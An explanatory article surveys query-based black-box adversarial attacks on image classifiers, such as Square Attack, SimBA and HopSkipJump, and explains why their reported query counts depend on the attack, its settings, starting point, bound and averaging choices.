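# How black-box attack query counts depend on the attack, its settings and its starting point

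## What is a query count, and what can change it?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label for what it shows. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues took a photograph of skiers that Google's Cloud Vision service correctly labelled "skiing". They produced a picture that still looks like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog", with a score of 91%. They could only send pictures to the service and read its answers, and had no access to the model's code or internal numbers.

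In a black-box attack, the classifier under attack is called the target model, and it stays fixed throughout. A query is one input sent to the model, together with the answer it returns. The query count is the number of queries an attack makes on one image before it first succeeds. This number matters in practice because queries take time and often cost money. Ilyas and colleagues quote a commercial image-screening service that charged more than $2.40 per thousand predictions, so an attack of a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Researchers also use the count to judge the model's robustness. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers 29 query-based attacks, divides the average count by the attack's success rate and treats a higher ratio as a sign of a more robust architecture. Many other factors also affect the count, and how far this interpretation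 can be trusted depends on them.

### The rules of a single attack

Suppose a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories, correctly labels the skiing photograph "ski". The classifier receives the photograph as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, with three colour values for each of the 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker wants to change these numbers so that the label changes but the picture does not visibly become a picture of something else.

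The perturbation bound, written epsilon, is the largest change the attack may make, as measured by a stated norm. In the l-infinity norm, epsilon caps the change to each value separately. If values are scaled from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.05, a common choice, lets each colour value move by at most about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In the l2 norm, epsilon caps the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An l2 bound of 5 allows 25 values to change by their full range, or all 150,528 to change by about 0.013. There is no simple conversion between the two norms. Changing every value by 0.05 stays within the l-infinity bound above, but the l2 length of that change is about 19, which exceeds the l2 bound of 5.

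An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, such as "snowmobile" or "teapot", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label, such as "Siberian husky".

Attacks also differ in which model outputs they use. A score-based attack uses the score or probability that the model gives each class, so if "ski" falls from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker can tell that the last change helped. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, which is "ski" in both cases. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the other common names, soft-label and hard-label. Because of this difference in feedback, the two kinds of attack usually search in opposite directions. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, a score-based attack starts from a correctly labelled picture and works towards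 a wrong label while staying within the bound, whereas a decision-based attack starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. A decision-based attack may therefore have a misclassified picture from its first query, but it has not succeeded until that picture lies within epsilon of the original picture of the skiers.

Finally, researchers choose a query budget, the number of queries after which an unfinished attack stops and counts as a failure. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that papers typically set it at around 10,000 or 100,000. They studied budgets of 1,000 and below.

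### The count as a function of eight things

With these rules in place, one can write the query count as a function:

**T(model, image, bound, goal; attack, settings, start, seed)**

The attack sends the model a sequence of pictures. The query count, T, is the position of the first picture that both stays within the bound and receives a label that meets the goal. A single iteration of the algorithm may use several queries, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out, so a run's iteration count can be lower than its query count.

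The four arguments before the semicolon describe the problem, namely the classifier, the picture, how much the picture may change, and the goal of the change. The four after it describe the attacker. For example, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score-based attack that, in its l-infinity version, begins by laying vertical stripes one pixel wide over the photograph, each pushing the colour values up or down by the full epsilon. It then picks a square patch at a random position, pushes each colour channel in that patch up or down by the full epsilon, and queries the model. If the correct label's score has fallen relative to the highest score among the other labels, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another square. In this example, the attack is the procedure itself, and the settings are the numbers that the procedure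 leaves open, chiefly the share of the picture that the first squares cover. The start, or initialization, is the perturbed image from which the search begins, here the striped photograph. The seed is the number that fixes all the random choices, so that anyone can repeat the run.

Other attacks differ in these same four places. Many estimate the gradient, the direction in which the model's loss (a number measuring how wrong its answer is) changes fastest. One way is to query the model with a faint random pattern added to the photograph and again with the same pattern subtracted, compare the scores, and average over many patterns. An attack may also use a prior, an assumption or outside knowledge about which perturbations are likely to work, such as the assumption that neighbouring pixels should change together. The outside knowledge can come from a surrogate model, a classifier that the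 attacker has and uses in place of the target to guess good perturbations.

T is a single number once all eight arguments are fixed, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same picture. In the table below, one argument changes at a time, and the numbers are invented. In the base case, attack P uses step size 0.01 and starts from the unaltered skiing photograph with seed 1. It needs 400 queries to make model A give any wrong label while staying within an l-infinity bound of 0.05.

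| Argument changed | Base case | New value | T (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 400 |
| Model | A | B | 900 |
| Image | skiers | another ski photograph | 35 |
| Bound | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2,600 |
| Goal | any wrong label | "Siberian husky" | 9,000 |
| Attack | P | Q | 3,100 |
| Settings | step size 0.01 | step size 0.005 | 750 |
| Start | unaltered photograph | striped photograph | 240 |
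| Seed | 1 | 2 | 520 |

Swapping the model raises the count to 900, and halving the step size raises it to 750. The two increases look similar to someone who sees only the counts. If one research group publishes 400 for model A and another publishes 900 for model B, the gap shows that B is harder to fool only if the other seven arguments match, and a reader can't check that from the two numbers alone. Some models also have gradient masking, which makes gradients or their estimates uninformative even though adversarial examples exist. This can raise the count of an attack that relies on gradient estimates without making the model any safer from an attack that doesn't.

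Andriushchenko and colleagues report how the average query count of their own attack varies with the model and the perturbation bound. In untargeted attacks with an l-infinity bound of 0.05, it needed an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16-BN, three standard ImageNet classifiers of the time. Tightening the bound to 4/255, about a third of the size, raised the ResNet-50 average from 73 to 652. The ratio between models also changes with the bound, even though the attack is the same. Inception v3 took more than six times as many queries as VGG-16-BN at the looser bound, but only about 2.4 times as many at the tighter one (1,013 against 424, though the attack also failed on 5.4% of the Inception images there).

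The goal seems to matter most: on Inception v3, the average query count rose from 197 for untargeted attacks to 4,584 for targeted ones. But this comparison is less controlled than the others, because the targeted runs also used smaller starting squares, a different loss function and a budget of 100,000 queries instead of 10,000. There were sensible reasons for these changes (the original loss worked poorly for targeted attacks), but the 23-fold increase reflects all of them together with the change of goal. Comparisons that change only one factor are less common in the literature than one would hope.

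What the model returns affects the query count through the choice of attack, because an attack that needs scores cannot run on a model that returns only labels. This is why it is not one of the eight arguments. Ilyas and colleagues measured both cases on Inception v3, with a targeted goal and an l-infinity bound of 0.05. Their median was 11,550 queries with full scores and 2.7 million with labels alone.

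### From one image to a published number

T is measured on a single image, and Zheng and colleagues found that it varies widely between photographs of the same category. When they averaged T over 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category, the result hardly changed across five random selections. This is why papers report a figure for a whole set of images, and why that set often contains 1,000.

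The figure may be an average or a median, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an attack needs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 4,900 queries on five images. The average is 1,000, almost entirely because of the last image. The median is 30, and would be the same if the last image had needed only 50 queries. Real query counts are skewed in the same direction. For three attacks on one classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) lists averages of 233, 147 and 107 and medians of 116, 67 and 50. The ratio of average to median can be larger. On the VGG model, the attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues had an average of 31 and a median of 1, which means that the striped starting picture was already enough for at least half of the images it fooled.

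If the five invented runs had a budget of 1,000 queries, the fifth image would count as a failure. The published average would fall from 1,000 to 25 because it would cover only the four easier images, even though the attack and the model were the same. Only the failure rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack does not fool within its budget, would show the difference, rising from zero to 20%. An average over successes therefore means little unless the failure rate is reported with it.

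The choice of which images to average over can reverse a ranking. With an l2 bound of 5 on Inception v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues recorded an average of 651 queries for an older attack called SimBA-DCT and 1,100 for their own. However, SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images, compared with 7.1% for their attack. When they recomputed the averages over only the images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA-DCT's average barely changed, at 647, while their own attack's fell to 352. Much of their attack's higher average had come from hard images on which other attacks failed.

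Some researchers keep failed attacks in the average by counting each one at the full budget, which gives an average of 220 in the invented example. The average then depends heavily on the size of the budget. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule for an attack that paints thin rectangles over a small part of the picture, limiting the area covered rather than a norm. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50 at the 1% area setting, the paper reports an average of 4,551 queries with a budget of 5,000 and 8,183 with a budget of 10,000. At the smaller budget, the attack failed on roughly four images in five, and these failures alone contribute nearly 4,000 of the 4,551.

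The budget only determines which values of T we can observe, so it is not itself an argument of T. But an attack's settings can depend on the budget. The attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues shrinks its squares on a schedule scaled to the budget, so a larger budget changes the attack's moves and therefore its query count.

When a paper states that a model takes 1,000 queries to fool, the meaning of that number depends on what the paper held fixed. The average of 73 for ResNet-50 is for a fixed model, an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and an untargeted goal. It covers the successes among 1,000 images, with a failure rate of 0.0% at a budget of 10,000 queries. It is also specific to the attack used. With the same model, bound, goal and budget, an earlier score-based attack named Bandits averaged 727. A property of ResNet-50 alone would be the same for every attack. The natural candidate is the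 query complexity, which is the fewest queries with which any attack in a stated class can succeed. A run of one particular attack can only place an upper limit on it.

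## Why do attacks that see the model's scores need such different numbers of queries?

Bandits and Square Attack both have access to all of the model's scores, so the tenfold gap between their query counts on ResNet-50 must come from how each attack uses those scores.

A score-based attack tries to raise the model's loss until the label changes. (In a targeted attack, the number to raise can simply be the probability of the target label.) Write x for the current picture, L(x) for the loss there, and g for the gradient, a list of 150,528 numbers showing how fast the loss rises with each colour value. If the attack adds a small change δ to the picture, the loss rises by about

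**g · δ = |g| × |δ| × cos θ**

where |g| and |δ| are the l2 lengths of the gradient and the change, and θ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the change points straight along the gradient and 0 if it is at right angles to it. The attacker has no control over |g|, which depends on the model and the picture. An attack can only choose how long each change is and try to point it the right way, and it has to pay for this in queries.

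The direct way to find g is to nudge every colour value up and down separately. For Inception v3, which takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, Ilyas and colleagues put the number of queries at 536,406 for a single step.

### Measuring a direction before moving

Ilyas and colleagues' own attack goes by the name NES, after natural evolution strategies, the optimization method it adapts. It estimates the gradient from pairs of queries, adding and then subtracting a faint copy of each of m patterns of Gaussian noise, u₁ to uₘ:

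**ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) × Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ**

The number σ, set to 0.001, makes the copies faint. Each bracket, divided by 2σ, gives the slope of the loss along one pattern, so a pattern along which the loss rises steeply gets a large weight in the sum. The attack then takes a signed step:

**x ← clip(x + η × sign(ĝ))**

Each step moves every colour value up or down by η = 0.01, depending only on the sign of its entry in the estimate, then clips any value that has crossed the bound. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries (25 pairs) for each estimate, so their median of 11,550 queries for targeted attacks on Inception v3 corresponds to 231 steps. With a limit of a million queries, the attack failed on 0.8% of the images.

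An estimate from 25 pairs points almost at right angles to the true gradient. To see why, it helps to use the form in which *Prior Convictions* (2018), the paper that introduced Bandits, writes the estimate: AᵀAg, where the rows of the matrix A are the random patterns. Multiplying g by A measures the gradient along each pattern, and multiplying by Aᵀ adds the patterns back together with those measurements as weights. The estimate can thus contain only the part of g that lies in the space spanned by the m patterns. With d colour values in the picture, a random m-dimensional space captures on average a fraction m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. Random patterns in so many dimensions are also nearly at right angles to each other, so the weighted sum barely distorts that part. Taking the square root gives

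**expected cosine ≈ √(m / d) = √(25 / 150,528) ≈ 0.013**

which is an angle of about 89.3 degrees. A cosine of 0.1 would take about 1,500 pairs, or 3,000 queries for one step.

Keeping only the signs reduces the cosine by about another fifth. If all the gradient's entries were the same size, the estimate would get about 50.5% of the signs right, or roughly 76,000 right and 74,500 wrong. The step raises the loss because about 1,500 more signs are right than wrong. The rest of the movement uses up room within the bound without helping the attack. The errors differ from one estimate to the next, so they partly average out over many steps. NES adds to this averaging with momentum, which carries part of the earlier estimates into each new step.

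An attack can succeed with a poor direction because it needs only a small part of the gradient. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) repeated an earlier experiment that moves every colour value once, by a fixed amount, with only some of the signs correct. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits), getting the signs right for the 30% of values with the largest gradients was enough to fool the model on about 70% of 1,000 images.

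The quality of the estimate also depends on the target model. *NATTACK* (2019), which proposes a rival attack, reports that NES performs better on some networks than others, "probably because" the estimates become unstable when a network's loss is not smooth. The formula above assumes that the loss is close to a straight line over the distance of a probe, so the true value for 25 pairs may be lower than 0.013 on a network where it is not.

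### Keeping whatever helps

The 50 probes in NES only measure. None of them moves the picture, and the next step starts with 50 new ones. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the separate measuring stage. Their attack, SimBA, has a set of directions at right angles to one another and a step size s, and it repeats these steps until the label changes:

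1. Pick at random a direction q that the attack has not yet tried.
2. Query x + sq. If the correct label's probability falls, keep the change and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise query x − sq, and keep that change if the probability falls. If neither query helps, leave the picture as it is.

In the plain version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. Trying a direction takes one or two queries, and Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

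Changing a single colour value aligns with the gradient even less well than an NES estimate does. If all the gradient's entries were the same size, the cosine would be 1/√d, or about 0.0026. However, SimBA keeps every step that helps, and steps at right angles cannot cancel each other, so after k accepted steps the cosine for the whole perturbation is √(k/d). Reaching the NES estimate's 0.013 therefore takes 25 accepted steps, or 35 to 38 queries at the reported rate, and further accepted steps raise the cosine. The perturbation also stays short. Its l2 length is s√k, which is 1 after 25 steps at the paper's step size of 0.2. One NES step moves all 150,528 values by 0.01, which gives a length of 3.9, nearly all of it at right angles to the gradient.

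Guo and colleagues ran both attacks on ResNet-50 in the untargeted setting. NES averaged 28,174 queries and failed on 14.6% of the images, while SimBA averaged 1,665 and failed on 1.4%. SimBA's perturbations were also less than half as long, with an average l2 length of 3.98 against 8.27. I don't think better directions explain the whole 17-fold gap in queries.

 Ilyas and colleagues designed NES for an l-infinity bound, which allows long perturbations, and Guo and colleagues ran it with its default settings.

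NES also does poorly in the newer benchmark by Zheng and colleagues (journal version 2025). Even with a very loose bound of 32/255, it failed on 21% of the images, while every other score-based attack in the comparison succeeded on all of them.

If the cosine depends on √(m/d), smaller pictures should take fewer queries. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour values, so 25 NES pairs would give a cosine of about 0.09 instead of 0.013. Guo and colleagues ran SimBA on CIFAR-10 with the settings they had used for ImageNet, and targeted attacks took a median of 297 queries, compared with 7,038 on ImageNet. The direction of the difference fits the formula, but the classifier changed along with the picture size. The CIFAR-10 classifier was trained separately and chooses between 10 labels instead of 1,000.

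NES and SimBA build up their perturbation gradually, while Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter uses the full perturbation from its first query. An l-infinity bound allows every picture inside a box around the original, and at a corner of that box every colour value has moved by exactly epsilon. If the loss were linear, the best picture in the box would be the corner where each value has moved in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. The attacker would then need only the signs of the gradient entries, not their sizes.

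SignHunter starts with a random list q of plus and minus signs, one for each colour value, and queries x + εq. It flips all the signs, queries again, and keeps the flip if the loss is higher. It then does the same with the first half of the list, the second half, each quarter, each eighth and so on. Every flip costs one query. Flipping a block changes the loss by about

**−2ε × Σ qᵢgᵢ, summed over the values in the block**

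so the attack keeps a flip when the wrong signs in the block outweigh the right ones, counting each by the size of its gradient entry. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give a favourable example in which all the entries are the same size and the first guess happens to be right in one half of the list and wrong in the other. SignHunter then finds every sign in three queries, whereas flipping the signs one at a time would take one query more than there are values.

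A full SignHunter pass down to single values guarantees a result at least as good as one signed step along the true gradient, provided the probes measure the slopes accurately. For 150,528 values, that pass takes 524,287 flips, far more than a budget of 10,000 queries allows, but the attack rarely needs to go that far. It averages 129 queries on ResNet-50, and 127 flips are enough to work down to 64 blocks of about 2,350 values each. With a random first guess and gradient entries of equal size, the cosine between the guessed signs and the true gradient at that point is about 0.8 × √(64/150,528), or 0.016.

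A signed NES step built from the same number of queries would have the same cosine, so SignHunter's direction is no better. Its advantage here is that each query moves every value by 0.05 and may already change the label, while the NES step would move each value by only 0.01.

### Why Square Attack changes squares

Square Attack also stays at the corners of the box and costs one query per step, but it gets more from its directions. In the l-infinity version, each step is

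**δ = +2ε or −2ε inside a random h × h square, with one random sign per colour channel, and 0 elsewhere**

**x_new = clip(x + δ); keep x_new if the loss is higher**

Every value is already ε above or below the original, except where that would take it outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding or subtracting 2ε and then clipping therefore either moves a value to the opposite side or leaves it unchanged. After the step, the changes within each colour channel have the same sign throughout the square, whereas a SignHunter flip reverses the signs the block already has. The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels, and later ones are smaller.

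Andriushchenko and colleagues argue for square updates based on how convolutional networks process an image. The first layer slides small filters, each an s by s grid of weights, across the image and outputs the weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at each position. If an update changes some of those pixels by at most epsilon, the output changes by at most epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights on the changed pixels. The attacker does not know the weights, so the best it can do is choose a shape that covers the whole filter at as many positions as possible.

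For a fixed number of changed pixels, they prove that this shape is a square, or as close to one as the number allows. With 100 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 10 by 10 square contains the filter at 64 positions and a 5 by 20 rectangle at 54. A 2 by 50 strip and 100 isolated pixels contain it at none.

This argument covers only the first layer, and only the largest possible change in its output. It also doesn't explain why each colour channel should have a single sign. An edge-detecting filter may have weights that add up to zero, so it wouldn't respond to a uniform change in the square's interior. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the uniform sign because they observed that networks are particularly sensitive to it.

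Their ablation, an experiment that removes one design choice at a time, tests both. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 images with an epsilon of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The runs below all started from the striped picture and succeeded on every image.

| Shape of the update | Signs within the update | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent for every value | 401 | 48 |
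| Scattered pixels | one per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent for every value | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

These runs isolate the effect of the update's direction better than any comparison between whole attacks, because scattered and square updates change the same number of pixels by the same amount and each use one query. Grouping the pixels into a square cuts the average number of queries from 401 to 153 when the signs are independent, and from 339 to 73 when they are shared. Sharing the sign lowers the average only a little when the pixels are scattered, but halves it within squares. Most of the gain comes from putting the pixels next to each other, since rectangles do nearly as well as squares.

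If neighbouring entries of the gradient were unrelated, a uniform square would align with the gradient no better than scattered pixels with random signs. The fivefold drop from 401 to 73 queries suggests that neighbouring entries tend to have the same sign, which gives a uniform change to a patch a larger cosine with the gradient. Alternatively, large changes to neighbouring pixels may reinforce each other in ways the gradient does not capture, because it describes only small changes. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures query counts, not cosines.

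Even the worst result in the table, 401 queries, is well below the 727 that Bandits needed on the same model. Bandits refines NES by reusing earlier estimates and assuming that neighbouring pixels behave alike, which the scattered updates don't assume. Part of Square Attack's lead must therefore come from something other than the squares, and its full-size steps are an obvious candidate.

### The attacks side by side

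The same paper compares Square Attack with several other attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. All the attacks are untargeted, with an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The two whose names start with DFO use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate perturbations and create new ones from the best. The averages and medians cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50: failure rate | Average | Median | VGG-16-BN: failure rate | Average | Median |
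|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 | 2.0% | 394 | 36 |
| DFO-CMA | 0.0% | 270 | 143 | 0.1% | 219 | 107 |
| DFO-Diagonal CMA | 1.2% | 417 | 20 | 0.5% | 211 | 2 |
| SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The failure rates are all low, so images missing from the averages can explain little of the spread. The medians on VGG run from 1 to 107, a wider range than that of the averages. The attacks also rank differently by median than by average. Bandits has by far the highest average on VGG, but its median of 36 is lower than SignHunter's 43, because Bandits needs few queries on the typical image and very many on some others. The ratio between attacks also varies by model. Bandits needs about 5 times as many queries as Square Attack on Inception v3, 10 times as many on ResNet-50 and 13 times as many on VGG.

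The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning attack, and most of the competing attacks were run using their own code and the suggested parameters. An independent benchmark by Zheng and colleagues agrees on the main points. Among score-based attacks without a surrogate model, it ranks Square Attack first of the random-search attacks and SignHunter first of the gradient-estimation attacks.

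### Steps that cannot be undone

The comparison is less clear under an l2 bound, because SimBA's query count depends on which directions it tries. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a variant, SimBA-DCT, in which each direction is a smooth wave pattern spread over the whole picture instead of a single colour value. When Guo and colleagues tried random directions on ResNet-50, adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the correct label's probability for 98% of the wave patterns, but for only 73% of the single values. Using wave patterns reduced the median for untargeted attacks from 944 queries to 582.

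But SimBA-DCT often stalls before it reaches a wrong label. Every accepted step adds the same amount to the squared length of the perturbation, however little it lowered the probability. With Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, an l2 bound of 5 allows (5/0.2)² = 625 accepted steps. The attack never reuses a direction, and because the directions are orthogonal, no later step can undo an earlier one. A step that helped at the start may be useless 300 steps later, when the image and its gradient have changed, but it still counts toward the bound.

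The l2 version of Square Attack can recover that share. At each step it picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length to strengthen the perturbation in the other. If the loss does not rise, it restores both. The perturbation's total length stays at the bound throughout, and the attack can keep redistributing it until the queries run out.

The failure rates on ResNet-50 fit this explanation. With an l2 bound of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of the images and Square Attack on 0.7%. In Guo and colleagues' own test, which had no l2 bound and allowed up to 10,000 iterations, SimBA-DCT failed on 2.2%. The restriction to smooth waves also causes some failures. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, although plain SimBA fooled every image.

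On ResNet-50, as on Inception v3, SimBA-DCT's average looks better than it should because the attack stalls on hard images, which are then left out of the average. Over the images each attack fooled, SimBA-DCT averaged 582 queries and Square Attack 616, but over the images that these two and Bandits all fooled, the averages were 563 and 287. The failure rates imply that Square Attack averaged between about 2,000 and 3,000 queries on the images that it fooled and at least one of the other two did not.

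Figures for one attack can also differ widely between papers. Guo and colleagues recorded an average of 5,251 queries for Bandits on ResNet-50, with failures on 19.5% of the images and an average l2 length of 5.00. Andriushchenko and colleagues, with an l2 bound of 5, recorded 939 queries and failures on 6.8%. The query counts differ more than fivefold for an attack with the same name on the same architecture, a larger gap than most of those between different attacks in either paper.

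## Why do attacks that see only the label need different numbers again?

SimBA, SignHunter and Square Attack all learn from small changes in a score, which an attack can't see when the model returns only labels. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that the label normally changes only when a picture crosses the decision boundary or moves close to it. This boundary is the surface separating the pictures the model labels "ski" from all others. Most decision-based attacks therefore work along that surface, approaching the original from the misclassified side. They may start, for example, from the skiing photograph blended with enough random noise to change its label.

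### A query count needs a distance threshold

A run of this kind has no natural end, because further queries only bring the misclassified picture closer to the original. Let D(n) be the smallest distance at which the attack has found a misclassified picture after n queries. The query count for a perturbation bound ε is then

**T(ε) = the smallest n for which D(n) ≤ ε**

and it exists only once someone has chosen ε, which in this setting often goes by the name of distance threshold. Many papers avoid the choice by reporting D(n) itself. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, mainly compare attacks by the median distance after a given number of queries, because these attacks can hand over an adversarial example whenever they stop.

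In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) measured such curves for three attacks, described below. The table gives the median l2 distance for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, over 100 images from ten categories.

| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

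If the median distance after n queries is below ε, the attack has brought at least half of the images within ε, so the median of T(ε) is at most n. For the same model and images, these distances therefore put HopSkipJump's median query count below 1,000 at a threshold of 10, between 1,000 and 5,000 at a threshold of 5, and between 5,000 and 20,000 at a threshold of 1.

The threshold ε can also change whether OPT or the Boundary Attack needs fewer queries on this ResNet-50. At a threshold of 20, OPT's median count is at most 5,000 and the Boundary Attack's is above 5,000. When the threshold is 5, the Boundary Attack reaches it within 20,000 queries and OPT does not.

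Shukla and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much smaller query budget. They gave each attack 1,000 queries on a ResNet-50 and measured the share of images it brought within a given l2 distance. At a threshold of 5, the Boundary Attack did best with 8.5%, ahead of OPT (7.6%) and HopSkipJump (7.0%). At a threshold of 20, it did worst with 27.0%, behind OPT (32.5%) and HopSkipJump (28.4%). With a sample of under 1,000 images, the gaps at the tighter threshold could be chance, but OPT's lead at the looser one is less likely to be.

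The two papers report very different results for HopSkipJump. In Shukla and colleagues' run, it brought only 14.8% of images within a distance of 10 after 1,000 queries, whereas the median of 9.75 above means that it did so for at least half of the images in the other paper. The two papers used different images, and the code or the starting pictures may also have differed.

### The Boundary Attack

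*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which is close in spirit to SimBA: try a change and keep it if it helps. From a misclassified picture, it repeats these steps:

1. Move the picture sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same.
2. Take a small step towards the original.
3. Query the result. If the model still misclassifies it, keep it. Otherwise go back to the previous picture.

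The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. Every picture it keeps is closer to the original than the one before, so D(n) never rises.

Each query in the Boundary Attack gets a yes-or-no answer, and after a "no" the attack rejects the new picture and keeps the old one. Chen and colleagues give these rejections as one reason the attack is slow. A rejection shows that the boundary lies between the two pictures, but the attack makes no further use of this information.

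### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump uses the rejections to estimate a direction. Each iteration has three parts:

1. **Find the boundary.** Mix the current misclassified picture with the original, and use binary search to find the mixture at which the label flips. Each query halves the remaining interval. Keep the end that the model still misclassifies.
2. **Estimate a direction.** From that point, query B faint random perturbations and record which of them the model misclassifies.
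3. **Step away from the boundary.** Move along the estimated direction, deeper into the misclassified region. If the model labels the result correctly, halve the step and try again.

The next iteration's binary search then pulls the picture back towards the original, and it should stop at a smaller distance than before.

Write φ for the answer to a query, +1 if the model misclassifies the picture and −1 if it does not. The estimator in the second part is

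**v = (1 / (B − 1)) × Σ [φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄] × u_b**

where u₁ to u_B are random directions of length 1, δ is the size of the probe, and φ̄ is the average of the B answers. Directions that led to a misclassification get a positive weight and the others a negative one, so v leans towards the misclassified side. Subtracting the average helps when the binary search has stopped slightly inside the misclassified region. If 70 of 100 probes come back misclassified, the average is 0.4, and the weights become 0.6 and −1.4 instead of 1 and −1. The common answer then counts for less and the rare one for more.

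The binary search for the boundary has to be very precise because, in d dimensions, a random probe of length δ moves only about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If the picture is much further from the boundary than that, every probe returns the same label and the estimate is useless. Chen and colleagues therefore set δ to the current distance divided by d, and stop the binary search when the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) of the starting one for l2 attacks, or d⁻² for l-infinity attacks. For a picture of 150,528 values, the search takes 26 queries under l2 and 35 under l-infinity. The method also requires a model that accepts unrounded numbers, because at a distance of 30 a probe changes a typical colour value by only about five ten-millionths, which a service that stores pictures in 256 levels per colour would round away.

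With these settings, the query bill for an l2 attack is easy to add up. The number of probes in iteration t is 100√t, so the first iteration costs

**26 (binary search) + 100 (probes) + at least 1 (step size) = at least 127 queries**

The fourth iteration takes at least 227 queries and the hundredth at least 1,027. If each iteration needs only one step-size query, 1,000 queries allow 5 complete iterations, 5,000 allow 16 and 20,000 allow 42, not counting the queries used to find the starting picture. HopSkipJump's distance of 9.75 in the table therefore comes from about five iterations.

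One might expect these directions to be much worse than those of a score-based attack, because each answer is a bare yes or no. They aren't. Xu and colleagues derive how well a sum of signs matches the true gradient when the q random directions are at right angles to one another:

**average of cos² θ = (1/d) × [(2/π)(q − 1) + 1]**

With exact slopes instead of signs, the average squared cosine would be q/d. Discarding the sizes therefore multiplies the squared cosine by about 2/π, which lowers the cosine itself by about a fifth. HopSkipJump's directions are nearly at right angles because there are so many dimensions. Its first 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.021. NES, which uses two queries for each slope, gets 0.018 from 100 queries.

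The binary search, which a score-based attack does not need, explains only a little of the higher counts. It takes 26 of 127 queries, and a smaller share later. How the attack uses its direction matters more. Square Attack has to find any input that gets a wrong label inside a fixed box, whereas HopSkipJump starts far outside that box and has to use its direction to work its way in.

A rough calculation shows why the last part of this journey is expensive. It borrows an idea from GeoDA, an attack that treats the boundary near a picture as flat. In the account by Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, GeoDA estimates the perpendicular to the boundary from label flips, as HopSkipJump does, and then walks from the original picture along that estimate until the label changes. Suppose the flat boundary is at distance h. A walk whose direction has cosine c with the true perpendicular reaches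 it after a distance of h/c. With N probes, c is about 0.8√(N/d), which gives

**D ≈ 1.25 × h × √(d/N)**

After 1,000 probes, the picture is about 15 times as far from the original as the nearest misclassified one, and after 20,000 it is about 3.4 times as far. Halving the threshold takes four times as many queries. HopSkipJump's measured medians fall faster than the formula predicts. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the median fell from 2.30 to 0.84, whereas the formula predicts a halving. Real boundaries are not flat over such distances, and HopSkipJump makes each new estimate at a point closer to the original.

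In Chen and colleagues' own comparisons, their attack, HopSkipJump, did better than the others in every setting they tabulate. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it found adversarial versions of about 70% of pictures within an l-infinity distance of 8/255. The Boundary Attack took 20,000 queries to reach that share. Targeted attacks took far longer. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median l2 distance for a targeted attack was still 38.79 after 5,000 queries and 10.95 after 20,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the harder goal and partly to the starting picture, an arbitrary photograph from the target category.

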